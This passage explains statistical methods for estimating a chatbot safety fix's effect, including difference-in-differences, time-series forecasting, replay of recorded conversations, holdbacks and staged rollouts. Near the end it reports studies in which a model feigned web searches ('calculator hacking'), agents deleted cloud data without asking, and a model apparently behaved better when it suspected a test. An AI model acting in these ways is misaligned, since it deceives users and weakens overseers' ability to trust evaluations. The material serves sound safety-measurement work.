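The formula can fail when the groups contain different mixes of conversations. Suppose that 60% of crisis conversations and 20% of medical ones open with a long message, which makes 30% of all conversations. Suppose also that conversations with equally long openings would have had the same trend in both groups. The average change of −70 and the average effect of −40 still imply an average untreated trend of −30, but that trend could have come about in different ways:

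| Invented example | Long openings, without the fix | Short openings, without the fix | A's untreated trend | A's effect | B's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trend for both lengths | −30 | −30 | −30 | −130 | −10 |
| Only long openings improve | −100 | 0 | −60 | −100 | −20 |

Both rows fit the recorded changes and the average effect exactly. Bonander proves that this ambiguity is general. When the trend varies with a trait that is more common in some groups than in others, a single average effect does not determine the effect in each group with its actual mix of conversations. It does determine what the effects would be if every group had the same mix, provided that each group contains every kind of conversation.

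Ignoring the mix can reverse a ranking. In another of Bonander's simulations, three groups would have effects of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 if they had the same mix, but the simple formula gives 0.08, 0.25 and 0.42. Based on the simulation's settings, the groups' effects with their own mixes are 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24, so the formula gives very different estimates for groups whose effects are nearly equal.

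Bonander offers two remedies. The developer can estimate a separate average effect for each kind of conversation, such as those with long and short openings. It can also instead measure how the two kinds' trends differed in earlier months and assume that this difference continued. A similar correction works when the groups' own trends differed before the release. With this correction, in the variant where B's rate was falling by 15 a month instead of 30, an average effect of −40 gives effects of about −119 in A and −14 in B.

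### When some groups got more of the fix than others

A fix that reaches everyone can still change some conversations much more than others. Economists call the amount of treatment a *dose*. For a chatbot safeguard, the dose could be the share of a group's responses that the safeguard alters.

Suppose the safeguard alters 50% of responses in A and 10% in B. Dividing the contrast by the difference in doses gives −120 / 0.4 = −300. If the effect is proportional to the dose, it is −150 in A and −30 in B, and the untreated trend was −10. Applied researchers often use this ratio, but *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that when the treatment spreads in both groups, the ratio requires the effect on those newly reached to be the same in each group, as well as parallel trends.

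That assumption is doubtful here, because altering a response about suicide may prevent more harm than altering one about antibiotics. Effects of −130 in A and −10 in B, or −260 and −100 per full dose, fit the same data equally well. With only two doses, a straight line always fits, so the data cannot show whether the assumption holds.

#### Using barely treated groups as controls

With many groups, the developer can avoid assuming proportional effects if the fix barely touched some of them. de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2025), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, a paper since retitled *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, call such groups "quasi-stayers" and use them as controls:

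**average effect = average change − change in groups with a dose close to zero**

Suppose the developer sorts all its conversations into 500 narrow topics. The safeguard altered 20% of responses overall, but almost none in some topics. The harmful-output rate fell by 70 per 10,000 conversations overall and by 30 in those topics. The average effect is then −70 − (−30) = −40, which the developer could put into Bonander's formula. In every 10,000 conversations, the safeguard altered 2,000 responses and prevented 40 harmful ones, or one for every 50 it altered.

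This approach assumes that topics with high and low doses would have changed equally without the fix. A safeguard acts most often where the risk is greatest, so the high-dose topics probably started with higher rates and may have been improving faster. The developer can check whether the dose predicts changes in the months before the release. De Chaisemartin and colleagues ran this check on a study of American manufacturing jobs after China's trade status became permanent in 2001. The reform removed the threat of tariff increases of 2 to 64 percentage points, depending on the industry. Employment in the more exposed industries was following a different trend before the reform. Allowing each industry its own trend shrank the estimated job losses for 2004 by more than 40%.

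The method also needs many groups, because only those with the lowest doses serve as controls. In simulations with a true effect of 1.67, the standard error was 1.23 with 100 groups and 0.54 with 500. The tariff study had 103 industries, too few for a usable estimate of this kind. De Chaisemartin and colleagues instead assumed that the effect per unit of tariff threat varied linearly with the size of the threat.

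With quasi-stayers, the developer can also test whether the effect per unit of dose is the same at every dose. If it is, and parallel trends holds, the changes form a straight line when plotted against the dose. A straight line is weaker evidence without quasi-stayers, because effects that vary with the dose can also produce one.

#### When every group got a substantial dose

The television channel NTV, which the Russian government did not control, became available across the country in 1996. A study of 1,938 subregions used its reach to estimate how independent news affected voting. Coverage ranged from 28% to 91% of the population, so no subregion was close to untreated. The original regression implied that raising coverage from zero to 100% would increase the vote for one opposition party, SPS, by 6.65 percentage points.

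De Chaisemartin and colleagues tested for a straight line and rejected it for this party, which casts doubt on the regression. They then assumed that full coverage could have moved the vote by up to 13 points in either direction. Under that assumption, the average effect could be anywhere from −2.88 to 9.99, even before allowing for sampling error. To exclude zero, they would have had to assume that the effect was never larger than about 7 points, which is barely more than the original estimate.

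In simple cases, the width of such a range is:

**width = (highest effect allowed − lowest effect allowed) × lowest dose / average dose**

If a developer's least affected topic had a dose of 1% and the average dose were 20%, the range would shrink to one twentieth of its original width. If the lowest dose were 15%, the range would still be three quarters as wide.

#### What a comparison between doses leaves out

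Even if the developer knows each group's effect, it can't conclude that a larger dose would work better. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, distinguish the effect of the dose a group received from the effect of increasing that dose. Suppose the effects are −130 in A, at a dose of 50%, and −10 in B, at 10%. Suppose also that a dose of 10% would have lowered A's rate by 40. The difference of −120 then has two parts:

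- **−90** is the effect of raising A's dose from 10% to 50%.
- **−30** arises because A responds more than B to the same 10% dose.

Callaway and colleagues call the second part *selection bias*. To rule it out, the developer needs *strong parallel trends*, which requires groups with different doses to have the same average response to any given dose. The developer cannot test this with earlier trends, because no group had received any dose in those months. So a developer that wanted the safeguard to act more often in medical conversations would need other evidence that this would help.

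The dose should come from data that the fix could not have changed. Callaway and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Card examined a rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. Card measured each state's exposure by the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum before the rise. The developer can do the same by running its new safeguard on conversations recorded before the release and counting how many responses it would have altered.

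### Other companies' chatbots

A rival's chatbot did not get the fix, so it could in principle serve as an ordinary untreated group. Suppose the rate in a rival's crisis conversations fell by 30 in the same month. If A's rate would also have fallen by 30 without the fix, the effect in A is −130, with no need for group B. In practice, several things can spoil this comparison:

| What happened at the rival (invented) | Rival's change | Estimated effect in A | True effect in A |
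|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | −30 | −130 | −130 |
| It released its own fix, which lowered its rate by 50 | −80 | −80 | −130 |
| People in severe crises moved to it because the first chatbot now refuses more often, raising its rate by 20 | −10 | −150 | −130 |

The risk in the second row is serious because companies face the same news stories, lawsuits and regulators, and may respond to them within weeks of one another. A rival can change its model without announcing it, so the developer may not know. Some competing products also run on the developer's model and may have received the fix too.

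In the third row, the fix has affected the control group, so the no-interference assumption fails.

A more basic problem is that the developer can't normally see its rival's conversations. It can send the rival's chatbot a fixed set of test prompts every month, but this measures only changes in the rival's model. If the model stays the same, the results will be flat even in a month when a news event brings many more people in severe crisis to both chatbots. For a usable control, the two companies would have to sample real conversations the same way and have the same grader label them, perhaps through an outside body that both trust. They would also have to share their release dates, so the analyst could leave out months when the rival shipped its own fix.

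## Forecasting each group from its own past

A developer can also estimate the fix's effect in a group without comparing it with anything else. It uses the group's earlier rates to forecast what the rate would have been without the fix, then subtracts:

**estimated effect = recorded rate − forecast rate without the fix**

Any error in the forecast causes an error of the same size in the estimated effect. If A's rate would have been 350 without the fix and the developer forecasts 370, the estimated effect is −130, but the true effect is −110.

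The plain pre-post comparison is the crudest version of this. It uses last month's rate as the forecast, which assumes that each rate would have stayed flat without the fix, even though both had been falling by 30 a month. Last month's rate could still be the better forecast if the earlier falls came from smaller fixes that the team stopped shipping to work on this one.

### Extending the earlier trend

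*Interrupted time series* analysis projects the earlier trend past the release and measures how far the later rates depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for changes that reach a whole population on a known date and act quickly. The usual regression is:

**rate in month T = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X + error**

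T counts the months, T₀ is the month of the release, and X is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₁ is the monthly trend before the fix, β₂ is the jump in level at the release, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards.

In the running example, the months before the release are numbered 1 to 4, and the release is in month 5. For group A, β₀ is 520 and β₁ is −30, which gives a forecast of 370 for month 5. The recorded rate was 240, so β₂ is −130. For group B, the forecast is 120 and β₂ is −10. With only one month of data after the release, β₃ is unknown.

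Suppose A's rate in the next two months was 230 and then 220. The rate is now falling by 10 a month instead of 30, so β₃ = +20, and the estimated effect shrinks to −110 and then −90. The fix may be wearing off, or the old decline may have been about to slow down anyway, as it had to eventually.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally printed the last term as β₃TX, and their *Corrigendum* (2020) replaced it. With the original term, the same three months would give a β₂ of −230 in group A, which is the gap between the two lines at month 0, long before the fix existed.

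Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They had 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, which ranged from 600 to 1,100 a month. The regression estimated a fall of 11%, with a 95% interval from 7.5% to 13.6%. They decided beforehand to look for an immediate change in level and no change in slope, because earlier evidence suggested that the acute risks of passive smoking fade quickly. Choosing the shape of the effect after seeing the data makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

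The design does not protect against other events that happen at the same time. For example, Italian hospitals had been adopting a new diagnostic test since 2000, which could change how many coronary events they recorded.

Several curves can fit the same history but give different forecasts. For group B, a straight line forecasts 120 in the first month after the release, while a constant percentage fall forecasts about 130. By the fourth month, the forecasts are 30 and 81. A standard regression calculates its interval as if the chosen curve were correct, so the interval doesn't account for this difference.

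*Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) offers a method for treatments that reach everyone at once, which forecasts from a class of curves compatible with the earlier data rather than from a single curve. The interval widens as those curves spread apart. The interval still depends on which class of curves the analyst allows, and on the old pattern continuing. Cho applies the method to handgun purchases after the US Supreme Court's *Heller* decision, where anxiety about new gun restrictions after an election threatened the forecast. A factor that stayed constant throughout the earlier period can change afterwards, and no amount of earlier data would reveal its influence. Such breaks become more likely as time passes, so Cho considers estimates for the first periods after the event more credible.

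### A narrow window around the release

Regression discontinuity in time takes this preference for short periods further. In the basic procedure, described in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), the analyst fits one regression before the event and another after it, then looks for a break where they meet. The calculation resembles an interrupted time series, but the analyst uses only data close to the event and assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at that point. The result therefore covers only short-term effects, as *The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis* (2023) notes.

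For a chatbot, this means comparing days instead of months. Suppose the developer grades 20,000 conversations per group per month, spread evenly over 30 days. Suppose also that the old decline continued at one point a day, and that the fix immediately lowered the rates by 130 in A and by 10 in B. Comparing the average rates on either side of the release would give:

| Days on each side (invented) | Estimate in A, with 95% margin | Estimate in B, with 95% margin |
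|---|---|---|
| 30 | −160 ± 34 | −40 ± 22 |
| 7 | −137 ± 71 | −17 ± 46 |
| 3 | −133 ± 109 | −13 ± 70 |

A narrower window removes most of the drift, but the estimates become too noisy to use. Fitting a sloping line on each side would remove a steady drift even with a 30-day window, but it would roughly double the margins of error.

Rare harms make the trade-off worse. If group C's rate fell from 50 to 20, the three days before the release would contain about 10 harmful responses and the three days after it about 4. The estimate would be −30 with a margin of about ±37. The developer can narrow that margin by grading many more conversations from the days around the release, if it kept them and the group is large enough. It should also use whole weeks, because people may ask different things at weekends.

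### Forecasted treatment effects

Interrupted time series usually need a long history. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, show that a short one can be enough when there are many units, such as people or states. Their estimator has three steps:

1. For each unit, forecast the outcome without the treatment, using only that unit's earlier outcomes.
2. Subtract the forecast from the outcome recorded after the treatment.
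3. Average these differences over all the units.

**estimated average effect = average of (recorded outcome − forecast outcome)**

The individual forecasts can be poor as long as they are *unbiased on average*, meaning that forecasts that are too high cancel out those that are too low across units. Averaging over many units then shrinks the remaining error, provided the units' errors are mostly independent.

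Which forecasts are unbiased depends on how the outcome would have moved without the treatment. Botosaru and colleagues prove two results:

- If each outcome fluctuates around a fixed level, drifts as a random walk, or does both, any weighted average of earlier outcomes is an unbiased forecast, as long as the analyst fixes the weights in advance and they add up to 1. Last month's rate qualifies, and so does the average of the last four months.
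- If there is also a steady trend, the forecast has to include a trend at least as complex. A straight-line trend needs at least a straight line, and a curved one may need a quadratic.

A straight-line forecast needs only two earlier periods, one fewer than a quadratic. It is twice the last month minus the month before, or 2 × 400 − 430 = 370 in group A. The weights 2 and −1 add up to 1, so the forecast is also unbiased when there is no steady trend. A developer who is unsure whether the fall of 30 a month was a trend or a run of chance movements can use the straight line in either case.

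A more flexible forecast makes the estimate noisier. With 20,000 independent conversations in each of A's five months, the sampling error of the estimated effect is about 18 when the forecast is last month's rate, 20 when it is a straight line through all four earlier months, and 41 when it is a quadratic. The straight line gives a 95% interval of −170 to −90 in A and −36 to +16 in B, so it is unclear whether the fix helped in medical conversations at all.

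Botosaru and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 units, five earlier periods and a trend of 1 per period. A forecast that ignored the trend was wrong by 1 if it used only the last period and by 3 if it averaged all five. Straight-line and quadratic forecasts had almost no bias. In group A, the four-month average of 445 also ignores the trend, and it is 75 higher than the straight-line forecast.

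Their main application estimates the effect of US divorce reform on women's suicide rates in 36 states that changed their laws between 1969 and 1985. They forecast each state's rate from the five years before its reform, first with a straight line and then with a quadratic. Both showed a statistically insignificant decrease over the following five years, which agrees with earlier studies that had control groups. The intervals were wider than in one of those studies from four years after reform onwards. When they pretended that the reforms had happened up to three years early, they also found no significant effects. The agreement only modestly supports the method, because an insignificant result is compatible with a range of effects.

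The method also assumes that no unforecastable shock hits every unit after the treatment. The states adopted their reforms in different years, so one bad year would not have affected all the estimates in the same way. A chatbot's users all get the fix on the same day, so a shock to all of them would remain in the estimate, however many users the developer forecast separately.

### What the choice of forecast changes

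Here is what several reasonable forecasts imply for the running example:

| Forecast (invented example) | A without the fix | B without the fix | Effect in A | Effect in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four earlier months | 445 | 195 | −205 | −85 | −120 |
| The fall had stopped | 400 | 150 | −160 | −40 | −120 |
| The fall slowed to 15 a month | 385 | 135 | −145 | −25 | −120 |
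| The fall continued at 30 a month | 370 | 120 | −130 | −10 | −120 |
| Each rate kept falling by a constant percentage | 375 | 130 | −135 | −20 | −115 |

The first four forecasts each predict the same change for both groups, so choosing among them changes the size of each group's effect but not the difference between the two effects. The forecast in the last row predicts a larger fall in A than in B, so the difference changes slightly.

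The same pattern appears in real data that Botosaru and colleagues reanalyse. In the summer of 2015, large numbers of refugees suddenly arrived on some Greek islands near Turkey, while far fewer arrived on nearby islands. The outcome is the vote share of Golden Dawn, a far-right party, in 48 municipalities in each set of islands. Depending on the forecast, the party's share rose above its expected level by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points in the first set and by 0.6 to 3.2 points in the second. The difference between the two increases was always between 1.9 and 2.3 points. The original study had estimated 2.1 points with ordinary difference-in-differences.

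Forecasting a group from its own past assumes that its earlier pattern would have continued without the fix. Comparing groups assumes only that any departure from that pattern, apart from the fix's effect, is the same in both. Suppose the fix's true effects are −130 in A and −10 in B, and a general upgrade in the release month also lowered both rates by 40. The straight-line forecasts would give estimated effects of −170 and −50, both wrong by 40, but the contrast would still be −120. If a news event instead raised only A's rate by 40, the estimate for A would be −90 and the contrast would be −80, while the estimate for B would still be correct.

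The developer can combine the two methods by forecasting each group and then comparing the groups' departures from their forecasts. Botosaru and colleagues show that this comparison is valid even if the forecasts are biased, as long as the average bias is the same in both groups. The combined method helps when the groups had different trends before the fix. In the earlier variant where B's rate was falling by 15 a month, the straight-line forecasts are 370 and 135, the estimated effects are −130 and −25, and the difference is −105.

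*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) states that a comparison series can fully correct a forecast only if it responds to the shocks that threaten the forecast and is unaffected by the treatment. Group B is unaffected only if the fix did nothing there. The developer can instead use a placebo outcome, such as the rate of wrong dates, but to subtract a shock's effect, they have to know how strongly the shock affects harmful responses compared with wrong dates.

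Sometimes one group is much easier to forecast than the other. If medical conversations (B) have a long, steady history and crisis conversations (A) vary with the news, the developer can forecast only B. Adding the contrast to B's estimated effect then gives an estimate for A. This again relies on group parallel trends.

### Checking the forecast on earlier dates

A *backtest* uses a placebo date to check the forecast for a single group. The developer forecasts the next month from the data before that date and compares the forecast with what happened. In the running example, a straight line through the first two months predicts the third exactly in both groups, and a line through the first three predicts the fourth. A forecast of no change is 30 too high each time. These results favour the straight line, though they cover only two months.

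With two years of history, the developer could run about twenty backtests and use the spread of their errors to judge the real estimate. If forecasts one month ahead typically miss by 25, an estimated effect of −10 could easily be forecast error, while −130 is much larger than the usual miss. To estimate the effect three months after the release, the developer needs backtests that forecast three months ahead, because those errors are usually larger.

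The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a machine-learning method that chooses its forecasting model by repeated tests on earlier data. Botosaru and colleagues warn that such tests can select a biased forecast if they measure only accuracy. If the developer grades just 2,000 conversations a month in group A, forecasting with last month's rate would typically miss by about 70, and with a straight line through the last two months by about 110. The first forecast has smaller errors, but it is 30 too high on average, and that bias would go into the estimated effect. The developer should also check whether the errors average out to zero, and report the results from several forecasts.

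Cho points out that a backtest can reveal a bad forecast, but passing one does not confirm that a forecast is good. If a disturbance began well before the release, the model may have been fitted to it as part of the normal pattern and will then pass the backtest, even if the disturbance later distorts the estimate. A backtest also would not show that the earlier decline was about to stop.

### Errors that carry over and fixes that act slowly

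A month with an unusually high rate often comes after another one, because the same news story or group of users is still raising it. Statisticians call this *serial correlation* or *autocorrelation*. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* models it as:

**this month's error = ρ × last month's error + new random error**

If ρ is 0.5, 24 months give about as much information about the average rate as 8 independent months would. A regression that treats them as 24 independent months will give an interval that is too narrow. The running example has only four months, which is too few to estimate ρ.

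The assumed error pattern can change the estimate as well as its interval. *Nursing workforce trends in Kazakhstan, 2003–2024* compares the number of nurses per 10,000 people before and after 2014. The estimated change in slope was almost identical under two error patterns, at −2.18 and −2.16 a year. But the estimated jump in level was about a third smaller under one pattern than under the other, and the study concludes that the jump should not count as a substantive finding. The jump at release is usually a developer's main result, so the developer should report whether it holds up under a different error pattern.

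The shape of the assumed trend also matters when the developer models many groups together. *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) estimates overall and subgroup trends in a single model, instead of refitting a model to smaller and smaller subsets of the data. If that model assumes the wrong trend, its intervals can contain the true value less often than they should.

A fix can also take time to work, even if every user gets it on the same day. Long conversations that began before the release may continue in the old style. If the fix's effect grows steadily to full strength over the first ten days of a 30-day month, the average effect that month is five sixths of the full effect, so a full effect of −156 would appear as −130. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend treating such a period separately or modelling it as a gradual change. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis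 Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) suggests that when the effect may lag, it can be better to fit a model only to data from before the change and forecast from it, because the analyst then needn't specify the shape of the effect. The developer can plot the gap between the recorded and forecast rates for each week to see when it appears. The later weeks show more of the fix's full effect but depend on a longer forecast.

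## Building a comparison: replays, holdbacks and staged rollouts

A developer that kept its old model can run it again, either on recorded conversations, where no user sees the responses, or for some of its real users. Nobody can do the same to check the forecast in the study of Italy's smoking ban, because that would mean repeating 2005 without the ban.

### Splitting a change with replay

*Replay* means feeding recorded conversations to another version of the model and grading its responses. To replay group A, the developer takes crisis conversations from the month after the release, cuts each one off just before the graded response, and has the old model write that response instead. Suppose the old model's rate on these conversations is 370. The developer can also replay conversations from the month before the release with the new model. Suppose its rate on those is 265.

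| Harmful responses per 10,000 in group A (invented) | Conversations from before the fix | Conversations from after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 400 | 370 |
| New model | 265 | 240 |

The 400 and the 240 come from normal use, and replay supplies the other two. Subtracting and adding 370 splits the observed change:

**−160 = (240 − 370) + (370 − 400) = −130 + (−30)**

The first bracket compares two models on the same conversations, so the −130 comes from the change of model. The second compares the same model on conversations from two different months, so the −30 comes from the change in what users asked. Neither bracket requires a second group or an assumption about trends.

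Using 265 instead gives a different split:

**−160 = (265 − 400) + (240 − 265) = −135 + (−25)**

Both figures are correct, but they differ because the fix helps some conversations more than others and the mix of conversations changed. Suppose severe crises made up 20% of group A before the release and 17% after it, and the fix lowers the rate by about 268 in severe conversations and 102 in milder ones. The average effect is then about −135 with the earlier mix and −130 with the later one.

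The effect of the fix in the month after the release is therefore −130, and it would have been −135 a month earlier. The average of the two, −132.5, which some analysts would use, is not the effect in either month.

Replaying group B as well checks group parallel trends in the release month, which data from earlier months cannot do. If the old model's rate on B's later conversations is 120, then changes in what users asked lowered both groups' rates by 30, and the effect in B is −10.

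If a release contains both the safety fix and a general upgrade that would have shipped anyway, a replay that uses last month's model as the baseline will count the upgrade's effects as the fix's. The better baseline is the new release with only the fix removed, even if no user ever had that version.

Replay is also fairly precise. With 20,000 conversations, the standard error of the −130 estimate is about 8 to 17 per 10,000. It is smallest when the new model fails only on conversations where the old one also fails.

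### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale to predict a new model's behaviour rather than to evaluate a past fix. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer.

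Each forecast started with user messages picked at random from conversations with an earlier model. The new model read each conversation up to the chosen message and wrote the next response. A grader based on GPT-5 checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as unsafe help with self-harm or false claims about using a tool. After the release, the same grader checked real responses to test how accurate the forecasts had been.

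Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's usual test is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

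The forecasts of size were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 when the true rate is 10. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

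These comparisons are a slightly imperfect test. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then revised them after the release but before seeing the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the competing methods, and both corrections made replay look worse by comparison.

Two of the misses were large. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it were searching. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. For responses that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot, replay predicted 10.6, close to GPT-5.2's 12.6, but the rate rose to 32.1.

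Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find the source of such errors. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between that result and the rate in real use had to come from the replay set-up or from chance. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replayed responses differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

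The study also shows why a developer needs a comparison. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models. OpenAI was changing system prompts and other settings in those months, so not all of that variation came from users.

### Using replay to look back

A forecast made before the release runs the new model on old conversations. In group A, it would have predicted a rate of 265, and the actual rate was 240. To evaluate the fix after the release, the developer needs the old model's rate on new conversations, which is 370.

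This removes one source of error, because the conversations now come from the right month. But the developer can never check the 370 against real use, since the old model served nobody that month. If the 370 were off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the rate without the fix could be anywhere from 247 to 555, which puts the effect between −7 and −315.

The developer can reduce this risk by replaying both models, even though it already has the new model's rate from real use. Suppose the replay set-up lowers every rate by 15, giving 355 for the old model and 225 for the new one. The difference is still −130, whereas comparing the old model's replayed rate of 355 with the new model's recorded rate of 240 would give −115.

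OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, by replaying the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff with each. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is about 7 per 10,000 runs, with a standard error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

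A more serious concern is that Astra may have behaved better in the replay because it suspected a test more often than Sol did, in which case part of the improvement might not appear in real use. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

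The problem seems smaller in ordinary chat. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as real use or tests, the model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests.

#### Rare harms and tools

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even behaviour well above that rate yields few examples. In GPT-5.4's first weeks, about 5 responses per 100,000 reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, so a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about ten such responses.

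Tools are harder to replay than text. If the old model searches the web today, it will find different pages than it would have last month. If it edits files or sends messages, it could do real damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked those aids. In the later comparison of Astra and Sol, the figure for Astra was 42.6%.

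#### Replay with public conversations

Regulators and outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat, a public collection, in 2023 and 2024. They compared the results for five OpenAI models with the rates of misalignment in real use.

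The old conversations were surprisingly useful. Across three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, which is a particular weakness for studying crisis conversations.

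An outsider who still has access to both versions of a model could run them on WildChat and compare the rates. This would estimate the fix's effect on WildChat's conversations. It would not show how much of the company's −160 came from the fix, because WildChat's conversations come from neither the month before the fix nor the month after.

### What replay leaves out

Replay changes only one response, so it misses cases where a bad answer leads to a worse one a few messages later. The developer could have another model play the user and continue the conversation, but the result would then depend on how realistically that model imitates the user. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were trying to predict overall rates. Later turns may matter more in long conversations about suicide.

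The recorded conversations also contain the other model's earlier responses. When the old model responds to the tenth message in a conversation, the first nine may be calmer and more careful than if it had been responding from the start. Its rate of harmful responses may then be too low, which would understate the fix's effect. The developer can check for this by comparing the models only on users' first messages, which no earlier response can affect, though this misses harms that build up slowly.

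More fundamentally, replay takes the conversations as given, even if the fix changed them. Suppose the new model's caution drives some people in severe crisis away, causing 20 points of the 30-point drop that replay attributes to users. Without the fix, the rate would then have been 390, not 370, so the fix's full effect is −150.

The fix may be outside the model, such as a classifier that sends conversations about suicide to a more careful model. In that case, replaying conversations through only the underlying models from before and after the release will show no difference. The developer has to replay them through everything that shapes a response, including the system prompt, filters, routing rules and stored memories about the user. It should save a working copy of all this before the release, because a model file alone may not reproduce the old product.

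Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments, and used data only from users who allow it. If people in crisis often choose temporary chats, the replayed sample will under-represent them.

### Holding back the fix from a few users

A holdback keeps a small random share of users on the old version. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, and news events and other product changes reach both. The difference between the groups' rates in the same month is therefore the effect of the fix, including its effect on what people ask.

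Suppose group A has 500,000 conversations a month and the developer holds back 1% of users, which gives 5,000 conversations on the old version. If their rate is 370, its standard error is:

**√(0.037 × 0.963 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0027, or about 27 per 10,000**

Comparing them with 20,000 graded conversations on the new version gives an effect of −130, with a 95% interval from −186 to −74. If the variance doubles because many conversations come from the same people, the interval widens to −210 to −50.

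The developer should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise the same person might get a helpline number from the new model on Monday and behave differently with the old one on Tuesday. Users in one group can still influence users in the other, for example by sharing a wording that gets around the fix, but a small holdback keeps most of this influence out of the comparison.

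A holdback provides a control only while it lasts. If users learn to get around the fix in the third month, a holdback that ended after one month will miss it.

#### When withholding a fix is defensible

If the fix works as well as in the example, holding back 5,000 crisis conversations causes about 65 harmful responses that the new version would have avoided. A holdback four times as large would narrow the interval to about −164 to −96, but would cause about 260 such responses.

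Medical researchers usually justify withholding a treatment by *equipoise*, meaning uncertainty among experts about whether it helps. A developer may face the same uncertainty when a fix could make the model colder or more prone to refuse. But replay can remove much of that uncertainty without exposing anyone to the old model. A developer that has already seen the rate drop from 370 to 240 on the same conversations would struggle to justify a holdback in group A. The best remaining reason would be a specific worry that replay can't address, such as people in crisis leaving.

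The developer can instead hold back the fix only in medical conversations and use group parallel trends to estimate A's effect. With 5,000 held-back medical conversations, the standard error is about 25, slightly smaller than for a holdback in group A itself, and the holdback causes about 5 harmful responses instead of 65. The developer has to accept the parallel-trends assumption, but that seems better than withholding help from people in crisis. This works only if the product can apply the fix by topic.

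A holdback of a safety fix should be no larger or longer than needed to measure the fix's effect. The developer should set a rule in advance for ending it early if the old version proves clearly worse, and someone outside the team that built the fix should be able to enforce that rule. The statistical analysis has to account for repeated looks at the data, because a developer that checks every day and stops at the first significant difference will too often stop on one that is due to chance.

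### Releasing in stages

Many developers release updates gradually to catch faults before everyone has the new version. Users who are still waiting can serve as a control group, and the developer only needs to randomize the order and record when each user gets the fix.

Suppose a random half of users get the fix on Monday and the rest on Thursday. From Monday to Wednesday, the difference between the halves is the effect of the fix over its first three days. Grading 5,000 crisis conversations in each half gives a standard error of about 34. From Thursday there is no untreated group, so measuring later effects requires another method.

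If the developer releases the fix country by country, or to paying customers first, the early and late users differ from the start. The comparison then depends on assuming parallel trends between the two groups, and it estimates the effect on the early users.

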